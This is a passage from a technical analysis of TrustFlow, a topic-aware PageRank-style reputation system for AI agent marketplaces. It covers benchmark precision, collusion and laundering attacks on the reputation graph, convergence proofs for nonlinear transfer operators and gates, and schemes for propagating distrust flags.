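The gate provides a second check. On the readable calls, projection without a gate had 68% precision and an average cosine of 0.730 between an agent's reputation and its description. At λ = 1, precision rose to 76% and the cosine to 0.908. At λ = 5, the gate shut out so much that the cosine was again 1.000, and precision was again 72%.

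The descriptions alone probably score about 72%. Compared with that baseline, projection gains three of the 50 places on the mixed graph and loses two on the 70 readable calls. Scalar gating loses five on the mixed graph and gains eight on the dense one, the only large improvement in the table. The same reasoning explains why squared gating settled in 4 rounds while projection took 12. Seliuchenko lists this speed as a strength, but an operator that passes on 1/384 of the reputation shrinks the error several hundredfold per round because it propagates almost nothing.

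The definition of a correct answer also favours the descriptions. An agent is correct if its domain matches the query. Its description states that domain, and also sets its restart prior and half of the direction of every hidden call it receives. The test measures whether propagation keeps agents in their fields, but it cannot show whether a high-ranking medical agent is better at medicine than a low-ranking one.

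*AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,759 real agents from public platforms and wrote 2,952 tasks. For each task, it ran the 20 agents that matched best on paper, and a language model graded the results. An agent counted as correct only if it did the task well. Of the top five agents returned by the best of 13 methods that searched by description, 37.5% were correct. That figure is probably somewhat low, because agents outside the 20 were never run. But it suggests that a matching domain is a weak guide to results, which leaves a gap for reputation to fill. Testing TrustFlow against outcomes like these would show whether it fills any of that gap.

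### Four attacks

Seliuchenko ran four attacks on the mixed graph using projection.

| Attack | What the attackers did | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 78% |
| Fake pair in another domain | Two finance agents called each other 30 times and five hubs 82 times | 78% |
| Fake pair in the same domain | Two medical agents called each other 40 times and also called four medical agents | 74% |
| Laundering | An attacker called a clean intermediary, which called a hub | 78% |
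| Vote ring | Five finance agents made 75 calls in a closed loop | 80% |

When the operators flagged the medical pair as malicious, the pair's gains disappeared.

Precision is the wrong measure for these attacks because the test counts a fake medical agent in the top five for a medical query as a correct answer. Precision would also rise if the finance ring pushed its members to the top of the finance query, and it did rise by one place. The attackers' final ranks are better evidence. The original malicious pair made 148 hidden calls and still ranked 39th and 42nd out of 50 by total reputation.

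Those calls could hardly have helped the pair anyway, because reputation flows from the caller to the agent it calls. In the laundering test, the attacker likewise sends reputation to the intermediary, which passes it to the hub. The attacker would therefore gain nothing under ordinary PageRank either, so the result is not evidence that the topic rule prevents laundering.

A more dangerous kind of laundering, which the tests did not include, moves a reputation from one subject to another in small steps. Projection blocks a direct jump, since a call perpendicular to the sender's subject passes on nothing. But a call at 30 degrees to it passes on cos 30°, or 87%, in the new direction. Suppose a medical agent A has two accomplices, B and C. A calls B at 30 degrees, B calls C at 60 degrees, and C calls A back at 90 degrees, all measured from medicine. If the accomplices make no other calls, the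 angles leave 0.87³, or 65%, of A's reputation, and damping reduces this to 0.85³ × 0.65 = 40%. A now holds 40% of its medical reputation as a reputation for an unrelated subject, without help from any honest agent. Adding accomplices reduces the loss from the angles but increases the loss from damping, and at α = 0.85 three calls preserve the most reputation.

Seliuchenko also derives a ceiling on what a closed group can earn. None of the operators lengthens a vector, so if nobody outside the group calls it, its total reputation S satisfies

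S ≤ αS + (1−α)T + C, or S ≤ T + C/(1−α),

where T and C are the group's total prior and total outside authority. An agent that nobody calls gets (1−α)T + C, so at α = 0.85 a ring can raise its members to 6.67 times what they would have alone. Honest agents usually stay below the ceiling because their off-topic calls lose reputation on the way, whereas a ring can write every call to match its members' descriptions. The ceiling also rises with every account if each new account receives a prior of the same length. The tests never used more than five attackers.

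### Matrices on the arrows

Vectors had moved along weighted arrows long before TrustFlow, mostly under linear rules. The general form puts a table of numbers, a matrix Mᵢⱼ, on each arrow:

xⱼ = α[P₁ⱼ x₁M₁ⱼ + P₂ⱼ x₂M₂ⱼ + …] + (1−α)vⱼ.

Squared gating fits this form exactly, with the squared entries of e on the diagonal of M and zeros elsewhere. Projection would also fit if it had no cut at zero. If no matrix lengthens a vector, the proof that the PageRank update is a contraction carries over, with the sum of the lengths of the difference vectors replacing the sum norm.

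Chung, Zhao and Kempton (2014), in *Ranking and sparsifying a connection graph*, used rotations as the matrices, for problems such as matching photographs taken from different angles. Their graph is undirected, and the walker carries a vector that rotates at every step. The graph is consistent if the rotations around every closed loop cancel out, so that a vector arrives pointing the same way whichever route it takes. They prove that for a walk restarting at one node, the lengths of the vectors on a consistent graph equal the ordinary PageRank scores. On an inconsistent graph, some of the length is lost. If half of a vector of length 1 arrives directly and the other half arrives turned by 90 degrees, the sum has length 0.71. If the second half is turned by 180 degrees, the sum is zero.

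*Matrix-weighted networks for modeling multidimensional dynamics* (Tian, Kojaku and colleagues, 2024) shows that, without a restart, a random walk on such a network either has no steady state or has an average vector that fades to zero at every node, unless the transformations around every loop cancel. TrustFlow's restart prevents a complete fade, but its vectors add up in the same way. Two endorsements of length 1 give an agent a total of length 2 if they are for the same subject and 1.41 if the subjects are perpendicular. If the subjects point in opposite directions, the endorsements cancel to zero, even though both customers were satisfied.

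A simpler linear form uses one matrix for all arrows. In *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, Parsegov, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2015) model people who hold opinions on several related topics. In each round, each person averages the neighbours' opinions, a shared matrix C mixes the topics, and the person's original opinion enters again, much like a restart. In their example, four people discuss fish and salmon, and one of them always holds +75 on fish and −50 on salmon. Another starts at +25 on both and ends at +60 and −19 if the topics are separate. With a matrix that ties salmon to fish, that person ends at +39 and +12, because liking fish now raises the opinion of salmon.

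C repeats the borrowing between skills at every step, so coding reputation leaks into medicine over every arrow, whatever the call was about. Parsegov and colleagues prove that the calculation converges from every starting point if and only if the spectral radius of the influence matrix times that of C is below one. For PageRank this becomes α × (spectral radius of C) < 1. If two topics each keep their full score and add a tenth of the other's, C has a spectral radius of 1.1, so the calculation converges at α = 0.85 but diverges at α = 0.95. With eight topics that all borrow a tenth from one another, the radius is 1.7 and the scores grow without limit even at α = 0.85. Scaling the rows of C to sum to one brings the radius back to one.

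Agents need not share a list of topics. *Opinion Dynamics on Discourse Sheaves* (2020) represents each person's opinions in a separate space and uses linear maps to translate them into the topics that two neighbours discuss. This approach might suit agents from different marketplaces, each with its own catalogue of skills.

All these models are linear. Doubling the sender's vector doubles what is passed on, and the sum of two vectors passes on the sum of what each would pass on alone. Scalar gating satisfies only the doubling rule, because its multiplier depends on the direction of the sender's whole vector, so a small change in that vector can change both the multiplier and the vector it multiplies.

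## What a transfer operator must satisfy

Scalar gating and the topic gates make TrustFlow's update nonlinear, so the convergence proof for PageRank does not cover it. Seliuchenko states a more general theorem that if every transfer operator has a Lipschitz constant of at most one, the update is a contraction with factor α and the reputation vectors converge to the same limit from any starting point. The theorem is correct in one particular norm, but scalar gating does not meet its condition, and a gate that depends on the sender's current reputation can violate it.

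### The general theorem

Let R and S be two sets of reputation vectors, and let dᵢ be the length of Rᵢ − Sᵢ at agent i. The distance between R and S is the sum of dᵢ over all agents. Suppose that no operator multiplies the distance between two inputs by more than L.

As in the PageRank proof, the constant terms cancel, so after one update the difference at agent j has a length of at most

αL(P₁ⱼd₁ + P₂ⱼd₂ + …),

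because a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. If each sender's outgoing weights sum to one or less, adding these limits over all agents gives

new distance ≤ αL × old distance.

If αL is below one, the update is a contraction, so it has a single fixed point and the error after k rounds is at most (αL)ᵏ times the starting error. Different arrows may use different operators, as long as L is a valid bound for all of them. Ordinary PageRank is the case in which each vector has one coordinate and the operator passes it on unchanged, so L = 1.

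By the same argument, if the constant inputs (the priors and outside authority) change by a total length of δ, the fixed point moves by at most δ/(1−αL), which is about 6.67δ at α = 0.85 and L = 1.

### Why the norm has to add up the lengths

TrustFlow scales the weights that each sender gives out, so the weights arriving at a popular receiver can sum to much more than one. Seliuchenko's proof sketch assumes that this sum is at most one.

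Suppose ten agents call only one hub, and two sets of vectors differ only at those ten agents, by 0.1 each in the same direction. If α = 0.85 and the operators pass the difference on in full, the hub's vectors differ by 0.85 after one round. The largest difference at any agent grows from 0.1 to 0.85, and the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences over all agents) grows from 0.32 to 0.85. The sum of the lengths of the differences falls from 1 to 0.85. The sketch does not specify a norm, but its conclusion follows from scaling the rows only if the norm is this sum.

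### Checking the operators

Projection passes on max(0, R·e) × e, where the call vector e has length one. Because e has length one, the dot products of two inputs with e differ by no more than the inputs do, and cutting negative values to zero cannot widen that gap. Projection therefore has L = 1, which it reaches when the inputs differ in the direction of e.

In practice it converges faster than this bound. If h calls i and i calls j, a change in what h passes to i reaches j multiplied by α, by the weight Pᵢⱼ and by the cosine between the two calls. Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most α times the weighted average of these cosines' absolute values, for the incoming call where that average is largest. If that average is 0.5 and α = 0.85, the factor is 0.425, and 11 rounds are enough to cut the error by a factor of 10⁴, compared with the 12 that Seliuchenko measured.

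Squared gating multiplies coordinate k by eₖ², so its L is the largest eₖ². This is at most one and, with 384 coordinates, usually much smaller.

The element-wise cut-off multiplies each coordinate by eₖ and sets negative results to zero, so its L is the largest |eₖ|, which is again at most one. The hybrid has the same limit because projection and squared gating do.

Seliuchenko argues that scalar gating has a Lipschitz constant L of at most 1 because its multiplier lies between 0 and 1. This shows only that the output is never longer than the input. L bounds the distance between two outputs relative to the distance between their inputs, and scalar gating can multiply the two inputs by different numbers. For example, if the multiplier is the input's cosine with e = (1, 0), it is 0.894 for the input (2, 1) and 0.707 for (1, 1). The outputs are (1.789, 0.894) and (0.707, 0.707). The inputs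 are 1 apart and the outputs are 1.098 apart, so L is greater than 1.

To find the exact L, let θ be the angle between R and e, with c = cos θ and s = sin θ. The output is cR. We then move R by a tiny step.

- A step of length a outwards, along R, leaves the angle unchanged. The output moves outwards by ca.
- A step of length b sideways, away from e, turns R and the output by the same small angle. The output moves sideways by cb. Its length also falls by sb, because the cosine falls.

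The output therefore moves by ca − sb outwards and cb sideways, and the square of the total movement is

(ca − sb)² + c²b² = c²a² − 2csab + b².

Among all steps with a² + b² = 1, the largest value of this expression is

[1 + c² + √((1 − c²)(1 + 3c²))] / 2.

It peaks at c² = 2/3, where θ is about 35 degrees, and its value there is 4/3. (A step at right angles to both R and e only shrinks by c.) Scalar gating therefore has

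L = √(4/3) = 2/√3 ≈ 1.155.

The theorem now requires α < √3/2, or about 0.866. TrustFlow's default of 0.85 is just below this limit, so scalar gating still has a single answer. But each round is only guaranteed to multiply the error by at most 0.9815, instead of 0.85. Reducing the error by a factor of 10⁴ could take about 493 rounds instead of 57, and a change in the constant inputs could move the answer by 54 times its size instead of 6.67. The test run settled in 12 rounds, far fewer than the worst case.

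### Scalar gating above the limit

Scalar gating can have more than one fixed point when α is above the limit of 0.866. Suppose α = 0.9 and two agents, A and B, call only each other. A's calls point along (0.8, 0.6) and its constant input is (1, −0.72). B's calls point along (0.6, 0.8) and its constant input is (−0.72, 1). Scalar gating then has three fixed points.

| Fixed point | A's reputation | B's reputation |
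|---|---|---|
| Low | (0.86, −0.27) | (−0.27, 0.86) |
| Middle | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| High | (1.52, 0.60) | (0.60, 1.52) |

In the middle row, B's vector (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.8 with B's calls, so A receives 0.9 × 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.72). Adding A's constant input gives A's vector, (1, 0). If both agents start from their constant inputs, they settle at the low point. With the same calls and inputs, each agent's vector at the high point is 1.8 times as long as at the low point. If each call makes an angle of 35.3 degrees with its sender's reputation at the middle point, instead of the 36.9 degrees used here, a similar pair has several fixed points at any α between 0.866 and 1, so no proof could raise the limit on α for all graphs.

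### Gates between 0 and 1

A gate shrinks what the operator passes on. Seliuchenko writes that gates preserve the contraction guarantee and increase the contraction constant only slightly. This holds for a gate that depends only on the call, because it multiplies the operator's outputs for any two inputs by the same number. Two of TrustFlow's proposed gates are of this kind. One penalises calls whose text covers too many topics, and the other discounts calls for which the embedding model has low confidence.

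The main gate also depends on the sender's current reputation. TrustFlow's quick version multiplies the transfer by exp(−λ sin²θ), where θ is the angle between the input and the call. Suppose the operator is projection, λ = 5 and the call is (1, 0). For the input (3, 1), sin²θ = 1/10, so the gate reduces projection's output from 3 to 3 × 0.607 = 1.82. For (4, 1), sin²θ = 1/17, so the gate reduces the output from 4 to 4 × 0.745 = 2.98. The inputs are 1 apart but the outputs are 1.16 apart, because the larger input also points closer to the topic and so gets a larger multiplier.

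Sideways steps do more damage. The method used for scalar gating gives L² as the largest value, over all angles, of

e^(−2λs²) × [c² + s²(1 + 2λc²)²].

| λ | L | Guarantee holds for α below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gate) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.918 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.695 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 0.490 |

Any λ above zero makes L greater than one. Seliuchenko tested λ = 1 and λ = 5, but with the Kullback–Leibler version of the gate. At α = 0.85, the quick version would have no guarantee at either setting. The Kullback–Leibler version also depends on the sender's reputation, so the published proof does not cover it.

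Here is a case where the gate changes the outcome. Two agents call only each other, always on the topic (1, 0). Each has the constant input (1.33, 1), with α = 0.9 and λ = 5. Projection never adds to the second coordinate, so that stays at 1. If both agents have the same first coordinate x, then sin²θ = 1/(1 + x²), and a fixed point must satisfy

x = 1.33 + 0.9x × e^(−5/(1+x²)).

Three values of x do.

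| x | Value of the right-hand side | Its slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1.948 | 1.948 | 0.84 |
| 3.715 | 3.715 | 1.05 |
| 7.923 | 7.923 | 0.96 |

Scores near a fixed point move towards it if the slope there is below one and away from it if the slope is above one. If both agents start below 3.715, they end at 1.948, and if both start above it, they end at 7.923. Without the gate, the only fixed point would be x = 1.33/(1 − 0.9) = 13.3.

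The choice of start matters in practice because Seliuchenko suggests starting each run from the previous scores, which should take only two or three rounds when less than 1% of the calls have changed. Suppose an outside endorsement raises the first coordinate of both constant inputs from 1.33 to 1.38. The two lower fixed points disappear, and a run to convergence ends at 9.02. If the endorsement then expires, a run from the old scores falls only to 7.92, while a run from the constant inputs gives 1.95, so the expired endorsement leaves the pair with about four times the reputation it would otherwise have.

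An operator can avoid this by measuring the angle from the call to the sender's description or restart prior, instead of to the sender's current reputation. The gate is then a fixed number on each arrow, and L stays at one. The same change fixes scalar gating. However, the gate no longer adapts as an agent builds a record in a new subject.

The theorem also doesn't cover TrustFlow's other version, which rescales every vector to length one after each round. Rescaling can move vectors farther apart, as with (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), which are 0.14 apart before it and 1.41 apart after. Projection achieved 78% precision on the mixed graph with this version and 72% with the version the theorem covers.

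### Losing the guarantee is not divergence

If αL is one or more, the theorem does not apply, but the calculation may still work. TrustFlow's vectors remain bounded because the limit on a closed group's total reputation also applies to the whole network. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from a bounded, closed and convex set into itself has a fixed point, so at least one fixed point exists for every α below one.

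Uniqueness and convergence need separate arguments. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026), which studies agents that adjust their beliefs to their neighbours', also treats them separately. It proves that a fixed point always exists and gives a condition that guarantees only one. It then describes a case that fails the condition but still has a single fixed point, and a pair of agents with several fixed points.

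The gated pair shows the same gap. At α = 0.85, the general bound is αL = 1.73, which is above one. When the calls share one topic, the pair still has a single answer for any constant inputs, because these calls stretch differences by a factor of at most 1.164, and 0.85 × 1.164 = 0.989. Calls on two different topics can stretch differences by the full L = 2.04, and then several answers are possible at the same α.

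Scores can also fail to settle. At α = 0.9, if one gated agent starts at 1.948 and the other at 7.923, they swap values in every round forever, because each computes its new score from the other's. Averaging each new score with the old one, giving the new score twice the weight, stops the swapping, and both agents settle at 7.923. The system still has three fixed points.

Testing one solution for stability does not establish uniqueness either, since each of the two outer fixed points is stable under small changes. *Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion* (2026) makes this distinction for neural networks that define their output as a fixed point, noting that a test at one solution is local and cannot rule out others. The paper also describes how to guarantee uniqueness by defining the answer as the minimum of a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) function. An update can still diverge from that minimum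 if its steps are too large. For example, x² has its only minimum at zero, but repeatedly replacing x with −2x moves away from it.

### Topics coupled by a matrix

If the same matrix C mixes the topics on every arrow, the exact test is still Parsegov and colleagues' condition that α × (spectral radius of C) < 1.

The contraction theorem can be much stricter than convergence requires. Suppose an operator C halves both coding and data-science scores on every arrow and also adds the sender's full coding score to the receiver's data-science score. C has L = 1.21, so the theorem guarantees convergence only for α below about 0.83. But data-science scores never feed back into coding scores, so the spectral radius of C is 0.5 and the calculation converges for every α below one.

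A high score on one topic can also lower the score on another. In another example by Parsegov and colleagues, people discuss vegetarian and all-meat diets, and C has the rows (0.8, −0.2) and (−0.3, 0.7). Its spectral radius is one, so the calculation still converges whenever α is below one.

Cutting negative scores to zero makes the rule nonlinear, so the exact test no longer applies. *Implicit Graph Neural Networks* (2020) proves a sufficient condition for updates of the form x = φ(Mx + v), where φ acts on each coordinate separately and never increases the difference between two inputs. If the matrix of absolute values |M| has a spectral radius below one, the update has exactly one solution, and repeating the update converges to it. In the diet example, the rows of |C| sum to one, so the condition holds for any α below one. For some other matrices, the limit on α is lower. If C has rows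 (0.5, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.5), its spectral radius is 0.78, but that of |C| is 1.1, so the condition holds only for α below 0.91.

A program might also learn C from data. *Provably Convergent Subgraph-wise Sampling for Fast GNN Training* (2023) requires the product of one number for the graph and one for the learned matrix to stay below one. Since this is awkward to enforce during training, the paper sets a stricter limit on the matrix's norm, which rules out some matrices that would have given convergence, including the one in the coding example above.

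### Rules that preserve order

Some useful operators have no finite Lipschitz constant L. For example, an agent might pass on the square root of its score so that very high scores count for less. Near a score of 0.01, a small change in the score changes the output by about five times as much, and this factor grows without limit as the score approaches zero. The update still has a unique fixed point if every agent has a positive constant input.

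The proof measures the distance between two lists of positive scores with Thompson's metric, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio between an agent's scores in the two lists. Taking square roots halves this distance, so a largest ratio of 4 becomes 2. Taking weighted sums cannot increase the largest ratio, and adding the same positive constant to two numbers brings their ratio closer to one. The update is therefore a contraction with factor 1/2, whatever α is.

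Nonlinear Perron–Frobenius theory generalises this argument to maps that are order-preserving and subhomogeneous. A map is order-preserving if raising an input never lowers any output. It is subhomogeneous if halving all the inputs leaves every output at least half its previous size, and likewise for other fractions. Akian, Gaubert and colleagues (2004) prove in *Iteration of order preserving subhomogeneous maps on a cone* that an order-preserving map never increases Thompson's distance if and only if it is subhomogeneous.

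These two properties alone do not guarantee a single answer. Undamped PageRank on two agents that call only each other has both, yet its scores can alternate forever. The 2004 paper shows that if the scores stay bounded, at worst they settle into such a cycle, and that with three scores the cycle is at most six rounds long. *A unified approach to nonlinear Perron-Frobenius theory* (2021) notes that a map that preserves order and doubles its outputs when its inputs double can still have several solutions.

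A strict version of subhomogeneity removes the ambiguity. Cavalcante and Stańczak (2018), in *Spectral radii of asymptotic mappings and the convergence speed*, use it to analyse wireless networks, in which each transmitter's power depends on everyone else's. If the outputs are always positive and scaling up all inputs always raises the outputs by a smaller factor, the map has at most one fixed point, and if one exists, repeated application converges to it from any start. Whether one exists depends on how the map behaves for very large scores. PageRank with positive constant inputs then behaves like αPᵀ, whose spectral radius is α, so a fixed point exists when α is below one. The square-root rule grows more slowly than its inputs, so its radius is zero and a fixed point always exists. The guarantee does not cover speed, and Cavalcante and Stańczak warn that the error need not shrink by any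 fixed factor per round.

This theory does not cover gates that compare a call with the sender's reputation. Under the cosine gate and scalar gating, an increase in the sender's off-topic reputation lowers the on-topic reputation it passes on. These gates are meant to do this, but it breaks order preservation. The theory also does not suit embedding vectors, because their coordinates can be negative and a larger coordinate does not mean more reputation. It does suit non-negative scores, such as one score per domain, and for these it also covers some rescaling. *Stochastic Fixed Points and Nonlinear Perron-Frobenius Theorem* (2016) shows that dividing all scores by their weighted total each round does not increase distances in a related metric, provided that the map preserves order and scales with its inputs.

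Ratios also show that a marketplace can get more than one solution when it computes the importance of its topics along with the scores of its agents. *Node and layer eigenvector centralities for multiplex networks* (Tudisco, Arrigo and Gautier, 2017) starts from a natural definition in which a node is important if it has links to important nodes on important layers, and a layer is important if its links join important nodes. Here a layer would be a topic. The paper gives an example with two nodes and two layers in which this definition has two solutions.

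| Solution | Node 1 | Node 2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Each solution reinforces itself. Node 1 has its heaviest links on layer 2, so a high score for node 1 makes layer 2 important, which raises node 1's score again. Node 2 and layer 1 reinforce each other in the same way.

Tudisco and colleagues restore uniqueness by taking the p-th root of each node's sum and the q-th root of each layer's sum. Their theorem guarantees a single answer if 2/q < p − 1. With a cube root for nodes and a square root for layers, each round shrinks the distance between two candidate answers, measured in a metric based on ratios, to at most 77% of its previous value. *Nonlinear Perron-Frobenius theorems for nonnegative tensors* (Gautier, Tudisco and Hein, 2023) extends the approach to many problems in which scores multiply one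 another.

### Scores that multiply each other

A marketplace could also require two endorsers for each recommendation and weight it by the product of their scores. This has the form of the equation in *Multilinear PageRank*. Its bound of α < 1/2 follows from how products respond to changes. For two lists of scores x and y,

xᵢxₖ − yᵢyₖ = xᵢ(xₖ − yₖ) + yₖ(xᵢ − yᵢ).

Let D be the distance between the lists in the sum norm. Because each list sums to one, the absolute values over all pairs add up to at most 2D. The product rule therefore has L = 2, and the update has the factor 2α. With products of g scores, the factor is gα, so the guarantee requires α < 1/g.

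Such rules are also sensitive to the choice of α. Under the two-endorser rule, moving α from 0.45 to 0.46 can shift the scores by up to 0.2 in the sum norm, by the bound in *Extrapolation Methods for fixed-point Multilinear PageRank computations* (2019). For ordinary PageRank, the bound for the same change is 0.036.

Above the bound of 1/2, *Multilinear PageRank* found problems with more than one solution and problems where the iteration did not converge. One three-node example, with α = 0.99 and every restart at node 2, has two solutions: one gives node 2 the entire score, and the other gives scores of 0.189, 0.366 and 0.445, so node 3 ranks first. On another problem, the iteration converged at α = 0.95 but oscillated at 0.96. Giving the new score a weight of 2/3 and the old score 1/3 made it converge, but the same remedy failed on a third problem at α = 0.97. The bound is a poor predictor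 of where failures start, since the second problem still converged at 0.95.

### A checklist for designers

1. Make each sender's outgoing weights sum to one or less, and prove convergence in the norm that adds up vector lengths over agents.
2. For each operator, find the most by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. Showing that it never lengthens a vector is not enough.
3. Keep α times that number below one, and use the product, not α alone, to estimate the number of rounds.
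4. Compute gates from data that stay fixed during the run, such as the text of the call or the sender's description.
5. Rescale the vectors once, after the run has finished.
6. If scores are non-negative and the rule preserves order, run it once from zero and once from a very high start. The two runs approach the lowest and highest fixed points, so if they agree there is only one.
7. For any other rule without a proof, try many starts. Disagreement proves that the answer is not unique, but agreement does not prove that it is.
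8. Until uniqueness is certain, start every run from the same fixed point of departure, such as the constant inputs, instead of the previous scores.

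## Negative ratings and accountability for endorsements

Bad ratings have little effect in most of the methods described so far. EigenTrust sets negative totals to zero, so a cheated customer stops endorsing the cheat but does not reduce the endorsements the cheat receives from others. Giving some arrows negative weights could fix this, but it does not fit the random surfer model, because the probability of following a link cannot be negative.

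### What an enemy's enemy counts for

*Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (Guha, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) describes further problems with negative ratings. If the matrix has negative entries, its leading eigenvector may contain complex numbers, which can't be used to rank participants. Adding a constant to every rating removes the negative values, but it also turns "no opinion" into mild approval.

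It is also unclear what distrust implies two steps away. Suppose A distrusts B, and B distrusts C. Multiplying the two negative ratings implies that A should trust C, which makes sense if B's values are the opposite of A's. But A may distrust B for being a poor judge, and someone whom even B looks down on may be worse still. If C also distrusts A, multiplying the three negative ratings around the loop gives the absurd result that A distrusts itself.

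Data from real networks mostly count against multiplying the signs of links. *Balance theory*, like multiplication, predicts that an enemy's enemy is a friend. *Status theory* treats a negative link as a claim that the other person ranks lower, so if A rates B negatively and B rates C negatively, A should rate C negatively too. *Signed Networks in Social Media* (2010) tested both theories on Epinions, Slashdot and Wikipedia and found that many of balance theory's basic predictions fail when the direction of links is taken into account. *Predicting Positive and Negative Links in Online Social Networks* (2010) found significant evidence for a single overall ordering of users, and essentially none for the opposed factions that balance theory implies.

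### Early methods

Guha and colleagues compared three treatments of distrust on Epinions, a review site whose 131,829 users had marked one another as trusted or distrusted 841,372 times. They hid one rating at a time and predicted it from the rest. Because 85% of the ratings were positive, the most informative results come from a balanced set of 996 ratings, on which guessing would be wrong half the time.

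| Treatment of distrust | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 18.0% |
| Spread trust only, then subtract distrust in one final step | 14.7% |
| Spread distrust like trust, multiplying the signs | 18.0% |

The one-step method won by 33 predictions. Luck probably accounts for part of the lead, because the settings were the best of 81 combinations and were chosen on the same trials.

De Kerchove and Van Dooren objected in *The PageTrust algorithm* (2008) that the final subtraction gives too much power to highly ranked pages, since one negative link from Yahoo could push a competitor to the bottom. In PageTrust, each surfer instead carries a list of distrusted pages, adds to it any pages the current page distrusts, and leaves the graph on reaching a listed page. In their five-page example at α = 0.9, one negative link cuts the target's score from 0.18 to 0.10 if surfers clear their lists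 at each restart, and to zero if they keep them. De Kerchove and Van Dooren observed convergence in experiments but did not prove it, because the scores and the lists influence each other.

*Self-Explainable Graph Transformer for Link Sign Prediction* (2024) describes another method, which gives the surfer a sign that flips on each negative arrow. An agent's score is the share of visits by positive surfers minus the share by negative ones. This is ordinary PageRank on a graph with two copies of every agent, so it converges at the usual rate. The method leaves the treatment of an enemy's enemy to an adjustable parameter.

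### TrustFlow's flags

TrustFlow subtracts distrust in every round. In its domain form, Seliuchenko adds a second matrix Q, built from moderation flags for spam or harmful behaviour. Within one domain, the update is

xⱼ = α[x₁P₁ⱼ + x₂P₂ⱼ + … − β(x₁Q₁ⱼ + x₂Q₂ⱼ + …)] + cⱼ,

where β sets the strength of flags and cⱼ collects the restart and outside authority. The rows of P and Q each sum to one.

Take two lists of scores that differ by dᵢ at agent i. In the next round, this difference reaches the agents that i calls, with weights adding up to α, and the agents that i flags, with weights adding up to αβ. Adding over all agents gives

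new distance ≤ α(1+β) × old distance

in the sum norm. The update is a contraction if α(1+β) < 1, or β < 1/α − 1, which is 0.176 at α = 0.85. Seliuchenko uses β = 0.15, so the factor is 0.9775, and reducing the error by a factor of 10⁴ could take 405 rounds instead of 57.

The cap makes flags much weaker than calls. At β = 0.15, an agent that directs all its flags at one target removes 15% of what an equally reputable agent adds by sending the target all its calls, so it takes seven such flaggers to cancel one such caller.

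Heavy flagging can push an agent's score below zero. A negative score would reverse the effect of the agent's own calls and flags, lowering the scores of agents it calls and raising the scores of agents it flags. TrustFlow therefore replaces negative scores with zero in every round, since doing so only at the end would leave their effects in other agents' scores. The convergence proof still holds, because replacing negative scores with zero never moves two scores further apart.

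The cap on β is exact in the worst case, even with the floor. Suppose four agents form two pairs, and each agent calls both members of the other pair equally and flags its own partner. With an even restart, α = 0.85 and β = 0.2, if the agents in one pair start at 0.25 each and those in the other start at zero, the pairs swap scores every round and the scores never converge. The same cycle occurs for any β at or above the cap.

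In Seliuchenko's test, flagging two malicious agents cut their reputation by 60–66% and left the ranks of legitimate agents unchanged. The test did not include false flags against honest agents.

### When the flagger's score sets the weight

Seliuchenko also weights flags by their severity and by the reporter's reputation, and gives cryptographically verified flags six times the weight of others. If the operator fixes these weights before the run, the proof still holds as long as each row of Q sums to at most one. But scaling every row to sum to exactly one cancels any factor that all of an agent's flags share. If an agent sends only one flag, it then has the same effect whether it is mild and unverified or severe and verified.

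If a flag is weighted by the flagger's current score, it subtracts an amount proportional to the square of that score, because the update already multiplies by the score once. As in *Multilinear PageRank*, multiplying two scores can double the distance between two lists of scores, so the condition becomes α(1+2β) < 1 and the cap on β falls to 0.088.

Weighting by the score relative to a typical agent's is riskier. Suppose a typical score is 0.01, α = 0.85 and β = 0.15. Two rivals flag only each other, and each receives 0.07 from the restart and from callers whose scores stay fixed. Their scores must satisfy

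x = 0.07 − 12.75y² and y = 0.07 − 12.75x².

One solution gives the first rival a score of 0.069 and the second 0.010, and another gives the reverse. Equal scores of 0.045 also solve the equations, but any small lead grows until one rival's score is seven times the other's.

*Exponential Ranking*, by Traag, Nesterov and Van Dooren, uses such weights. The influence of agent i is proportional to e^(kᵢ/μ), where kᵢ is its current reputation, the average of its ratings weighted by the raters' influence. A distrusted agent has less influence, but the ratings it gives keep their signs. For ratings from −1 to +1, the paper proves that the method has exactly one solution when μ is above 1. In its five-agent example with one negative link, the distrusted agent's influence is 0.171 at μ = 1, and the most influential agent's is 0.223. A strong penalty requires a smaller μ. At μ = 1/8, the distrusted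 agent's influence falls to 0.005, but the proof no longer applies.

### One budget for trust and distrust

TrustFlow has a cap because agents can flag others without giving up any of their endorsements. *A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2010) makes each agent divide a single budget between endorsements and flags, so that the absolute values of its outgoing weights sum to at most one. It also resets negative totals to zero in every round, so an agent with a negative total loses all influence, and the agents it flagged gain nothing from its distrust.

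With damping, the contraction proof then gives the factor α for any mix of trust and distrust, and a unit of distrust can cancel a full unit of trust. However, an agent has to give up some endorsement to flag anyone. Borgs and colleagues work without a restart, so some scores may not be unique. They prove that the final recommendation is still unique because it depends only on the scores of agents with first-hand opinions, which are unique.

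### RepuLink's two layers

All these methods penalise the distrusted agent but not the agents that vouched for it. RepuLink, by Wu and Konstantinidis, passes part of the blame back to the endorsers. It keeps two networks. In the endorsement layer, agents vouch for one another with a confidence between 0 and 1, and scaling each agent's endorsements to sum to one gives a matrix E. In the feedback layer, an agent's local trust in another is

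(positive points − negative points) / (positive points + negative points).

Eight positive points and two negative ones give a local trust of 0.6. A single rating gives a local trust of 1 or −1, whatever the rating's size. Setting negative values to zero and scaling the rows gives a second matrix, T.

The forward update mixes the two layers:

x = mTᵀx + (1−m)Eᵀx.

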